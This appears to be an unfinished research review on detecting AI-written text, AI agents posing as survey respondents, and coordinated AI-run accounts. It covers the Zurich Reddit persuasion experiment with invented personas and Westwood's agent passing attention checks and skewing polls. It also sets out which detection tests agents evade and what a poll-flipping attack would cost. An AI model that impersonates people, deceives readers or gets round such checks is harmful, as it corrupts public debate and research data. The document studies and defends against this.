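On longer texts, the best detectors of late 2026 make very few mistakes. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts, though one of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. On a smaller sample that also included AI-edited writing, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

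The models were less reliable when a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or edited the words. The leading ones detected the AI's involvement in about 80% of these texts, though some of the edits were very light. Such texts matter for fake public support because a person running a campaign can decide what to say and have a model write it in many voices.

AI text is also harder to detect when the model imitates a particular author. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in versions available in June 2026, on 500-word passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a basic prompt, the detectors missed at most 1% of the passages. When the models imitated an author whose work they had been shown, the detectors missed 10% to 18% overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific passages. Two detectors flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written,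 while the third flagged 4%.

These results are hard to apply to comment threads, because the documents Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words. The tests on very short posts mostly involved small generating models or older detectors. Current models may write more convincing short posts, but current detectors may also be better at catching them.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested generated comments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. They can give an award called a delta to a reply that changes their view.

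The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three conditions, to which the researchers assigned posts at random:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned awards, wrote the reply.

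In each condition, the software produced 16 drafts and another model chose the best. A researcher then reviewed the chosen draft for harmful content. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 awards, or about one for every 13 comments.

The abstract's results cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the researchers excluded posts that users later deleted. On these posts, 18% of personalised comments, 17% of generic comments and 9% of community-aligned comments received an award, compared with 3% of human comments. Personal details added little or nothing, and training on the forum's own successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive. The overall rate of 137 in 1,783 is lower than all three AI rates, possibly because the larger total includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts.

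*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The text was convincing enough for readers to argue with and reward, but Reddit's automatic filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts that posted it.

Neither figure is a proper detection rate. Nobody asked the users who they thought had written the comments, and some may have kept their doubts to themselves because the forum has extensive rules on civility. Users also had less chance to become suspicious of an account once a filter had hidden it. The filters may have reacted to the accounts' age or behaviour rather than recognising AI, and there is no figure for how many genuine new accounts they would have hidden in the same period. Thirteen accounts got past the filters, which could be enough to influence a discussion.

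The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users had not consented to take part, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The research director of a Cornell laboratory argued that it had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were debating people.

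The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unworkable, that they had checked every comment, and that the subject was important enough to justify the deception. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate.

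The study remains unpublished, so its results are known only from a short abstract the team wrote while the experiment was still running. Excluding more than half of the posts could have affected the award rates. The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret, because claims of personal experience, rather than the arguments, might have persuaded readers. Because a researcher reviewed each comment, the experiment does not show how a fully automatic system would have performed.

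### When generated messages are rare

A detector can look accurate in a test and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of generated messages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 messages are generated, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 human messages, so 67% of its accusations are right. If only 100 are generated, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, and only 15% are right. With $p$ as the share of messages that are generated, $t$ as the true-positive rate and $f$ as the false-positive rate, the share of correct accusations is

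$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a classifier correctly labels about 80% of both human and generated messages, roughly the level in the computational Turing test. If one message in a hundred is generated, only about 4% of the messages it flags as generated would actually be generated.

When generated messages are rare, a low false-positive rate matters far more than catching a few more of them. Even if only one message in a hundred were generated, about 99% of flags would be correct at the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon. But the same model flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human. If those were all mistakes and the same rate applied to all human messages, only 66% of flags would be correct. Small tests cannot rule out a rate that high, because a detector that makes no mistakes on 495 human passages could still have a true false-positive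 rate of up to about 0.6%.

Estimating how much text is generated is easier than deciding who wrote a particular message. In the second example, the detector flags 5.85% of all messages. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives the correct answer:

$$\frac{5.85 - 5}{90 - 5} = 1\%$$

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects its estimates for false positives and false negatives, but the correction is accurate only if the error rates it uses are accurate. If the detector's real false-positive rate on these messages were 5.85%, human writing alone would account for every flag.

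Evidence about the account can make a weak accusation much stronger. A detector that flags 90% of generated messages and 5% of human ones multiplies the odds that a flagged message is generated by 18. If 1 message in 100 is generated, a flagged message has a 15% chance of being generated (odds of 18 to 99). If a check of the account had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a second flag would raise that chance to 77% (324 to 99). Links between accounts can also add evidence. But a one-off comment to a government agency, like those in a 2019 experiment with generated comments about Medicaid, may have no account history to check.

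## AI agents that answer online surveys as people

Researchers have more to check in an online survey than in a single comment, because each respondent answers many questions and often has an account with the company that recruited them. A synthetic respondent is an AI agent (a language model connected to software that can operate a web page) that completes a survey while posing as a person. The researcher believes the respondent is real, unlike in silicon sampling, where the researcher simulates respondents on purpose.

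### Westwood's agent

The current debate began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in the journal PNAS. Westwood built a synthetic respondent using OpenAI's o4-mini. Each run began with a new persona, randomly drawn with weights so that age, gender, race, education, income, state and party resembled the US population. The agent used the same general instructions for every survey and kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. Westwood ran each core experiment 300 times, and the whole study comprised 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions.

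Researchers often screen out careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. The agent took 20 of these checks 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that a language model finds easy and most people find very hard, such as reciting part of the US Constitution.

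These figures cover only the agent's answers, because Westwood saved time by having the model answer the questions directly. He demonstrated the full process of filling in an online survey separately. The 99.8% figure therefore does not cover checks that monitor how a respondent uses the page.

Some of the answers looked unnatural. The personas named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood calls unrealistically high. Personas with postgraduate degrees got 95.5% right, and those who had not finished high school got 30%. None of the personas under 30 owned a home, while 94.3% of those over 65 did. Many young Americans own homes, so this gap looks like the exaggerated group differences that Suchecki and Florès found in simulated attitudes.

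The personality questionnaires produced equally odd results. Cronbach's alpha was 0.99 on a scale measuring how much people enjoy thinking, 0.70 on a short test of the main personality traits, and 0.49 on a "need for chaos" scale. For a ten-question scale, an alpha of 0.99 requires an average correlation of about 0.91 between questions, far higher than real people usually produce. Alpha was low on the chaos scale because the agent never endorsed two of the items, probably due to the model's safety training.

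Westwood did not compare the agent with a human sample, and he does not claim that its answers match those of a real population. *Just Be Human* (2026) later made such a comparison, rebuilding the part of the system that chooses answers and running it with 200 personas. Of these, 84 answered "I don't know" at least once, while none of the human respondents did. The researchers removed the "I don't know" option because it would have made the agent trivial to detect.

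### Effects on polls and experiments

A small number of fake answers can change who appears to be leading in a close race. If one candidate leads by one percentage point in a poll of 1,600 people, that lead is 16 people, and 17 extra respondents who all choose the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood applied this reasoning to seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Flipping the reported leader would have taken between 10 and 52 fake answers, depending on the poll, and moving the new result outside the margin of error would have taken between 55 and 97.

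The agent was easy to steer. When Westwood told it to favour Republicans, the share of personas preferring the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%, although the personas still reported about the same mix of party affiliations. A few dozen such answers would be hard to notice among 1,600 real ones, though a sample made up entirely of them would be obviously wrong.

Synthetic respondents could also distort experiments without anyone intending it. Westwood repeated a study of whether people are less willing to support a military strike on a democracy than on a non-democracy. In an earlier replication with real people, support was 41% for striking a democracy and 50% for a non-democracy. The agent's figures were 23% and 57%, a gap of 34 points rather than 9. When asked, the agent correctly guessed the study's purpose in more than 84% of trials. Answers like the agent's would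 make a real effect look much larger than it is, whereas careless human respondents usually add random noise, which makes the effect harder to find.

### What the agent did not demonstrate

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate confuses three different things:

- **AI-assisted answering:** a person takes the survey but uses a model for some answers, usually the written ones.
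- **Completing a survey from a link:** somebody gives an agent a survey, and the agent fills it in.
- **Living in a panel:** an agent keeps an account with a survey company, receives invitations and completes surveys over time without human help or detection.

Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey from a link. That is much easier than lasting in a managed panel, where the company can compare an account's identity, device and past behaviour across many surveys. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, compares the two tasks to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault.

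Rothschild and colleagues have competing interests, because one of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and David Rothschild used to advise it. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they then published it unchanged. They also overstate their criticism that Westwood withheld his code. He published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey platform, to prevent misuse. Their distinction is still sound, and Westwood acknowledges in his paper that an attacker would need to create accounts and have panels select them.

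### Prolific's test

Prolific tested its own software for recognising AI agents on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The software classified all of them correctly, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific each completed the survey 25 times. Prolific funded the research, and two of the authors work there, including the lead author, Gordon.

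The check wrongly flagged none of the 124 people, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. The result for agents is harder to generalise, because 25 runs of the same agent are likely to share the same weaknesses. The test therefore effectively covers five agents, and Westwood's was not among them. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invites Westwood to try his agent against the check. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an offer to collaborate on the study, and objected that outsiders could not verify its claims because Prolific had not given them access to the check.

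Westwood's main results don't account for the monitoring that platforms rely on, and Prolific's test didn't include the kind of custom-built agent that worries Westwood. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that nobody has independently validated platforms' defences against determined evasion.

### The dispute over contamination

Evidence that agents had already entered real studies was hard to interpret. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that unusual response-time patterns in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. Chetverikov's *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar offline task and found that the patterns did not justify suspecting bots. Van der Stigchel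 and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but used videos to show that agents could perform three typical behavioural tasks.

Westwood and Frederick (2026) also replied to the original letter, arguing that contamination was already substantial. According to *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), their evidence came from an audit that used typing speed and pasting to identify AI on one platform. Rothschild and colleagues respond that the reported rate is probably inflated, because nothing indicates that the audit first used established methods to discourage or filter out AI-written answers. They also object that Westwood and Frederick did not provide the questionnaire, the sampling procedure or the analysis.

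Pasting is especially ambiguous because a person may have copied the text from a chatbot or from their own notes. The audit is therefore better evidence of AI-assisted answering than of autonomous agents.

People who don't use AI can also look like bots. Between 2018 and 2023, Litman and his colleagues investigated suspicious accounts on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. When they asked the account holders to name pictured objects that are called different things in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that these were real people, many of whom wanted to earn money from surveys meant for Americans.

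### How common AI answers are

Zhang and colleagues made the most careful published measurement. They tried 12 detection tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people failed and that caught more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms and counted the respondents who failed at least one of the five.

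| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

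These figures are failure rates, not counts of agents. Participants at home may look up answers or paste text, which people supervised by a research assistant had little chance to do. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, overstate what the figures show by reading them as confirmation of significant penetration by bots on every platform.

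Gordon's Prolific-funded study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found far fewer agents. It tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms using Prolific's check and several behavioural indicators. It flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk responses as coming from agents, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI agents that the researchers ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. The study found that differences in the quality of human respondents had several times more effect than agents or AI assistance.

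Survey participants who use AI to help them answer seem to be much more common than autonomous agents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded copying, pasting and typing in a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in 8% of 50 Prolific responses and 83.7% of 49 MTurk responses, but saw no autonomous agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Westwood cites another Prolific study in which 34.3% of participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

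Estimates for Prolific range from under 1% to 45%, depending largely on whether researchers count agents, failed tests, suspected AI use or any copying and pasting. Differences in the surveys and their dates may also contribute to the range. Anyone quoting one of these figures as the rate of "AI contamination" should say which of these it measures.

Even a mixture of agents and people using AI can change a survey's findings. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

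### Which countermeasures worked

The typing test was the most effective in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The other four were a harder kind of reverse shibboleth, two tests with hidden instructions that only software would read, and an automated bot score. Together, the tests caught every fully autonomous commercial agent, even when the agents were given an expanded version of Westwood's instructions. Six independent experts who had not seen the survey also built agents to avoid detection, and the tests caught all of them. Agents working with a person's help sometimes escaped, and the tests caught only two-thirds of such responses from one commercial product.

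Many other tests were useless because they either caught almost no agents or wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people tested in person. Without the in-person results, a researcher could easily have mistaken a difficult question for a good bot detector.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found that no single check caught every agent, and one widely used traffic filter caught none. They tested nine combinations of models and software, running each 40 times. Every combination failed at least one check, but commercial agents and agents built from free components tended to fail different ones. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o that are now well behind the best.

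The agents' written answers distinguished them from 3,242 human participants better than their ratings or behaviour did. However, Rilla and colleagues compared each agent's average answer with the average human answer, and averaging over 40 runs can reveal a difference too small to notice in a single response. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that standard text detectors performed little better than chance on agents that imitated whole respondents. Combining several clues from each respondent's behaviour raised the average AUROC by 0.14 over the best of those detectors.

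Video checks may also help. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, but only 17% of 240 agent runs did. But Westwood reports that his agent easily passed audio and video checks, so the protection apparently depends on how the agent is built.

Researchers have also tried to discourage participants from using AI. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it and suspected none of them of doing so, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Blocking copying and pasting on MTurk lowered suspected AI use from 83.7% to 27.5%, although the second figure is a minimum and a rougher estimate because the usual clues were missing. With the block in place, 29.4% of responses were of very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. The block may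 have stopped some people from using a chatbot without making them more willing to answer properly.

### From one survey to many identities

Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The final version was never caught, although its designer did not try to evade the automated bot score. It took an average of 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1.

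That cost would deter someone who wants to make money from surveys, but not someone who wants to change a poll's result. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers in Westwood's highest estimate would cost about $324. Costs are also likely to fall. Westwood put the price of a typical survey at about five cents, and three of the agents that Rilla and colleagues tested ran on a single powerful computer with no usage fees.

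Getting enough accounts into the same poll is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members and a poll selects 1,600 at random. Each account has a 1.6% chance of selection, so an attacker would need about 3,250 accounts to get 52 fake respondents into the sample, and about 625 to get 10. The attacker would need fewer if real members often ignored invitations and the agents never did. Platforms where anyone can join and choose a survey may not select respondents at random. Westwood considers these platforms the most vulnerable, and considers polls that recruit people by postal address or random telephone dialling probably immune.

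Each account also has to go undetected over many surveys. If every survey carries an independent 1% risk of detection, an account's chance of lasting 100 surveys is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In practice the risks would not be independent, because accounts that use the same model and software share the same flaws, and a company that found one could remove many accounts at once. Keeping hundreds of identities active under the same company's scrutiny is therefore much stronger evidence of a threat to polling than passing a single check, or even a whole survey. Rothschild and colleagues call for experiments on whether agents can do this. The tests by Westwood, Prolific, Zhang and Rilla all measured performance on individual surveys.

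Researchers disagree about how to keep AI agents out of online surveys. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly, because their agent needed to know the tests in advance to avoid detection. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that this conflicts with the scientific practice of publishing methods, since makers of agents can learn what to fix from every published test. They expect platforms to turn to physical evidence such as video or eye tracking, which would be harder to fake but would require participants to give up more privacy. Undocumented workers and political minorities might then stay away, making the sample of real people less representative.

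## Detecting a generated crowd from its collective pattern

Comparing many accounts provides evidence that reading a single message doesn't. In the town where opinions on closing a street ranged evenly from 1 to 5, a hundred residents who all answered 3 would look very suspicious, even though nobody would suspect any one of them from that answer alone.

Comparing many messages can also reveal a difference that is too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose that software scores messages on some property, such as sentence length, and that generated messages score 0.1 standard deviations higher than human ones on average. If half of the messages are generated, a judge who relies on the score of a single message will be right only about 52% of the time. But the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of messages. If $d$ is the difference in standard deviations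 and $n$ is the number of messages, the average of a generated group lies

$$z = d\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors from the human average. For 100 messages this is 1 standard error, which chance could easily produce. For 1,000 messages it is 3.2, and fewer than one genuine group in 1,000 would score that high by chance.

Comparing messages with each other can be even more powerful, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of messages. Suppose that one in 10,000 pairs of comments by different people shares an unusual phrase, and that one in 100 pairs of generated comments does. A hundred comments make 4,950 pairs, so a genuine group would have about 0.5 matches on average and a generated group about 50. Ten comments make only 45 pairs, so even a generated group would probably have no matches.

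### What the calculation assumes

The first assumption is that somebody has already found the group. If only 100 of the 1,000 messages in a thread are generated, the thread's average rises by 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.3 standard errors. Reaching 3.2 standard errors would take 100,000 messages with the same proportion generated. Searching for the group also produces false alarms, since about 8 out of 10,000 genuine groups would score at least 3.2 standard errors above the average by chance.

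The human baseline must also be accurate. If people who discuss a certain subject score 0.1 standard deviations above the baseline, 1,000 genuine messages about it will look as suspicious as 1,000 generated ones. Collecting more messages only strengthens the false evidence that they were generated. The baseline can change over time, too. RMIT's *The Repost #2* (2025) quotes a researcher who says people increasingly adopt ChatGPT's phrasing in their own posts, which would bring the human average closer to the generated one.

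Finally, the errors in the messages' scores must be independent. Comments on one news story tend to use similar words and a similar tone, so their scores rise and fall together. The formula for the effective number of voices also applies here. With an average correlation of just 0.01 between messages, 1,000 messages carry as much information as about 91 independent ones, and the difference falls from 3.2 standard errors to less than 1.

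### Building a coordination network

To find the group, researchers look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method that later studies still use.

The researchers first guess what the accounts might have in common, then record the relevant traces. These could be the links, images or hashtags each account posts, when it posts them, or profile details such as its name and creation date. The researchers leave out accounts with very little activity because there is too little to compare.

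The next step is to measure the similarity between every pair of accounts. If two accounts have each posted 20 links and 15 of these are the same, they have posted 25 different links between them, so their Jaccard similarity is $15/25 = 0.6$. Popular links should count for less, since thousands of unconnected people may share the same news story. A common solution is to weight each link by $\ln(N/m)$, where $N$ is the number of accounts and $m$ is how many of them posted it. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that only 10 of them posted counts about ten times as much as one that 5,000 posted.

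The similarities form a network in which each account is a point and each tie shows how alike two accounts are. Researchers delete the weak ties and look for groups of accounts that remain closely connected. The cut-off is partly arbitrary. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) analyzed tweets about the 2019 UK general election and treated accounts as coordinated if they were linked by a similarity score in the top 1%. Such a rule always labels some accounts as coordinated, even if there was no campaign.

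That is one reason Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every suspicious cluster. In one case study, they looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same usernames at different times. One account changing its name is normal, but they found a cluster of six accounts that had shared seven names. Some of the names sounded pro-Trump and others anti-Trump, and the accounts appeared to be raising money from both sides. Other clusters contained a mixture of likely bots and humans, so coordination does not by itself show that software runs the accounts.

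### From copied text to generated text

*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists five signals used by one detection toolkit: reposting the same message, posting identical text, posting similar text, sharing the same link and replying to the same post. A model can word every message differently, which makes identical text nearly useless as a signal and weakens similar text. The other three signals depend on what the accounts do. In *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) argue for detecting fake behaviour rather than fake accounts, partly because campaigns now use old, compromised accounts whose profiles may be genuine.

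Evidence from a real botnet supports this approach. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. AI-text classifiers could not distinguish them from human accounts, but the accounts formed a dense cluster and kept replying to and retweeting each other, which revealed their coordination. However, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, note that the dataset came from tweets in which bots had accidentally revealed themselves. A more careful operator might also have left fewer signs of coordination.

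AI agents can develop such patterns without being told to coordinate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, ten of which had the goal of promoting a political candidate and a hashtag. When these ten knew who their teammates were, they formed a denser network, reposted the same messages more often and wrote more similar posts than when they knew only the goal. Knowing their teammates led them to coordinate nearly as much as discussing and voting on a strategy did. But the experiment does not show how clearly the ten would stand out among real people, because the 40 ordinary users were also AI agents and a goal of spreading one hashtag encourages conspicuous behaviour.

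### Older detectors and BotSim

Qiao and colleagues built BotSim to test whether existing bot detectors can detect accounts run by language models. They collected the activity of 1,907 real Reddit users in six news forums, then had GPT-4o-mini run 1,000 simulated accounts that posted and commented in a copy of those forums. The simulated accounts imitated real users' writing and activity levels. The researchers compared 11 detection methods on this dataset and five older ones. The table shows the accuracy of three of these methods on the new dataset and two of the older ones.

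| Method | Main evidence | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile and activity figures | 97.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Recurrent neural network | Text | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| BotRGCN | Profile, text and links between accounts | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

On BotSim-24, the text-based method was less accurate than labelling every account human, which would have been right for 66% of them. Qiao and colleagues retrained every method on each dataset, so the figures measure how well each kind of evidence works against the new bots. A detector trained only on old bots might do worse.

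A flaw in the dataset probably inflated BotRGCN's result, which makes it weaker support for studying connections between accounts than it appears. The researchers had collected the human activity in advance, so the simulated accounts could reply to real users but no real user replied to them. A method that analyses connections can learn to recognise this one-sided pattern, but the pattern would be less reliable on a real platform, where people answer bots. When the researchers reversed some of the connections to imitate such replies, accuracy at first declined.

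*TRACE-Bot* (2026), a newer detector, does much better on the same data, with a reported accuracy of 97.5% when it combines profiles, posts and interactions. Its accuracy was 99% with profiles alone, compared with 80% for posts alone and 55% for interactions alone. Profiles should not have been such good evidence if GPT-4o-mini had imitated real ones successfully, so the detector may have learned some quirk of how Qiao and colleagues created the generated ones. Other results are also inconsistent, with BotRGCN reaching no more than 69% in this study. Neither BotSim nor the tests of *TRACE-Bot* can therefore establish which behavioural signals would still identify bots on a real platform.

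### Planting campaigns in real Telegram data

Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform belong to a hidden campaign, so they cannot tell how many a detector has missed. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoided this problem by planting fake campaigns in a dataset of 1.07 million real posts from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. A Telegram channel sends posts to subscribers, and other channels can forward them.

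The researchers added groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to this data, all written by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. Each invented channel had ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four a day promoting a fictional story, for example that an invented relief group was diverting aid. The campaigns existed only in the researchers' files.

Five detectors were tested on 20 kinds of campaign. The table gives each detector's AUROC for ranking campaign channels above real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

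| What the detector compares | Campaigns it suited | AUROC | Harder campaigns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without one | No useful signal |
| Similar wording | Reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours | 0.74–0.80 |
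| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | Vague rumours, one post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Behavioural signals such as posting times and shared links do not depend on wording, but they can also fail, as they did when the campaign lacked those patterns. Similarity of meaning was the most robust signal. The detector converts posts into embeddings and looks for channels that publish posts with nearly the same meaning within six hours. It caught campaigns written half in Russian and half in English as easily as those in one language, because its embeddings place translations close together.

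The AUROC for the quietest campaigns was 0.94, but only about one of the ten most suspicious channels was fake. With around 195 real channels in the data, that AUROC means that about 12 of them rank above a typical fake channel. When each fake channel also retold the rumour in its own voice, the AUROC fell to 0.87 and the ten most suspicious channels usually included no fake ones.

The way the detector calculates its score helps to explain this. For each pair of channels, it divides the number of matching posts $c_{ij}$ by the channels' typical output:

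$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of posts they published. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest values. If 4 of a fake channel's 14 daily posts each match one post by every other fake channel, each value is about 0.29 and the score is about 1.4. With one campaign post out of 11, the score is only about 0.45. In one week of July 2025, a tenth of the real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis examined scored above 0.44. The quiet campaign had sunk into the normal range of channels that cover the same news.

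Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated version of Telegram, where Qwen wrote the posts of 100 channels. The meaning detector's AUROC fell to about 0.6, even for a campaign it had identified perfectly in the real data. This was partly because the simulated channels published more ordinary posts, which diluted the campaign. The larger problem was under-dispersion. The innocent simulated channels were so alike that their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real ones. A researcher who tested detectors only in such a simulation would badly underestimate how well they work. The result also suggests that semantic detection could become harder on real platforms if more people let AI write their posts.

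A classifier trained on short sequences of letters also separated the simulated posts from real posts by the same channels, with an AUROC of 0.96. Like the classifiers in the computational Turing test, it had been trained on text from the model that wrote the simulated posts, but a group can look suspicious for its style as well as its coordination.

### Low diversity as a warning sign

In an earlier study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, looked for signs of coordination among real sources without planting anything. They analysed about 353,000 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, covering six events or conflicts between 2023 and 2026. For each source, they calculated four measures:

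- **Vocabulary ($D$):** the average share of different words in a passage of 500 words.
- **Burstiness ($B$):** how unevenly the source spaces its posts. If the gaps between posts have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $(\sigma-\mu)/(\sigma+\mu)$, which is $-1$ for perfectly regular posting and approaches 1 for sudden bursts.
- **Repetition ($R$):** how many of the source's most common three-word phrases other channels also use.
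- **Similarity of meaning ($H$):** the average similarity between the embeddings of the source's posts.

After rescaling each measure from 0 to 1 within each event, they combined them into one score:

$$\text{SNC} = \tfrac{1}{4}(H + B + R - D)$$

A high score means that a source has little variety in its words and ideas, shares phrases with other channels and posts in bursts. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first in most of the events. But the scores are rescaled to be relative, so one source always ranks as the most suspicious, even if every source is independent.

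Several results show how easily innocent causes can trigger a warning. Members of r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit forum about military analysis, scored between 0.51 and 0.62 for similarity of meaning, higher than any Telegram channel in the two main conflicts, but they discuss a narrow subject in specialist language. On diplomacy between the United States and Ukraine, the highest-scoring channel was wartranslated, which translates reports from the front line, though that ranking was based on only 369 posts from all six channels.

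The combined score can also miss similarity that one of its own measures detects. Among the Telegram channels, the pro-Russian channel Rybar had the posts most similar in meaning on most events, but the lowest combined score on every event. Its posts are in Russian, so they share almost no phrases with those of English-language channels, and Russian's many word endings make their vocabulary look unusually varied.

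The study had no list of sources known to be synthetic or coordinated, so it could not calculate a detection rate. It also did not establish that AI had written any of the posts. Low diversity is a reason to examine a source more closely, but the r/CredibleDefense result shows that it is not proof.

### Capture the Narrative

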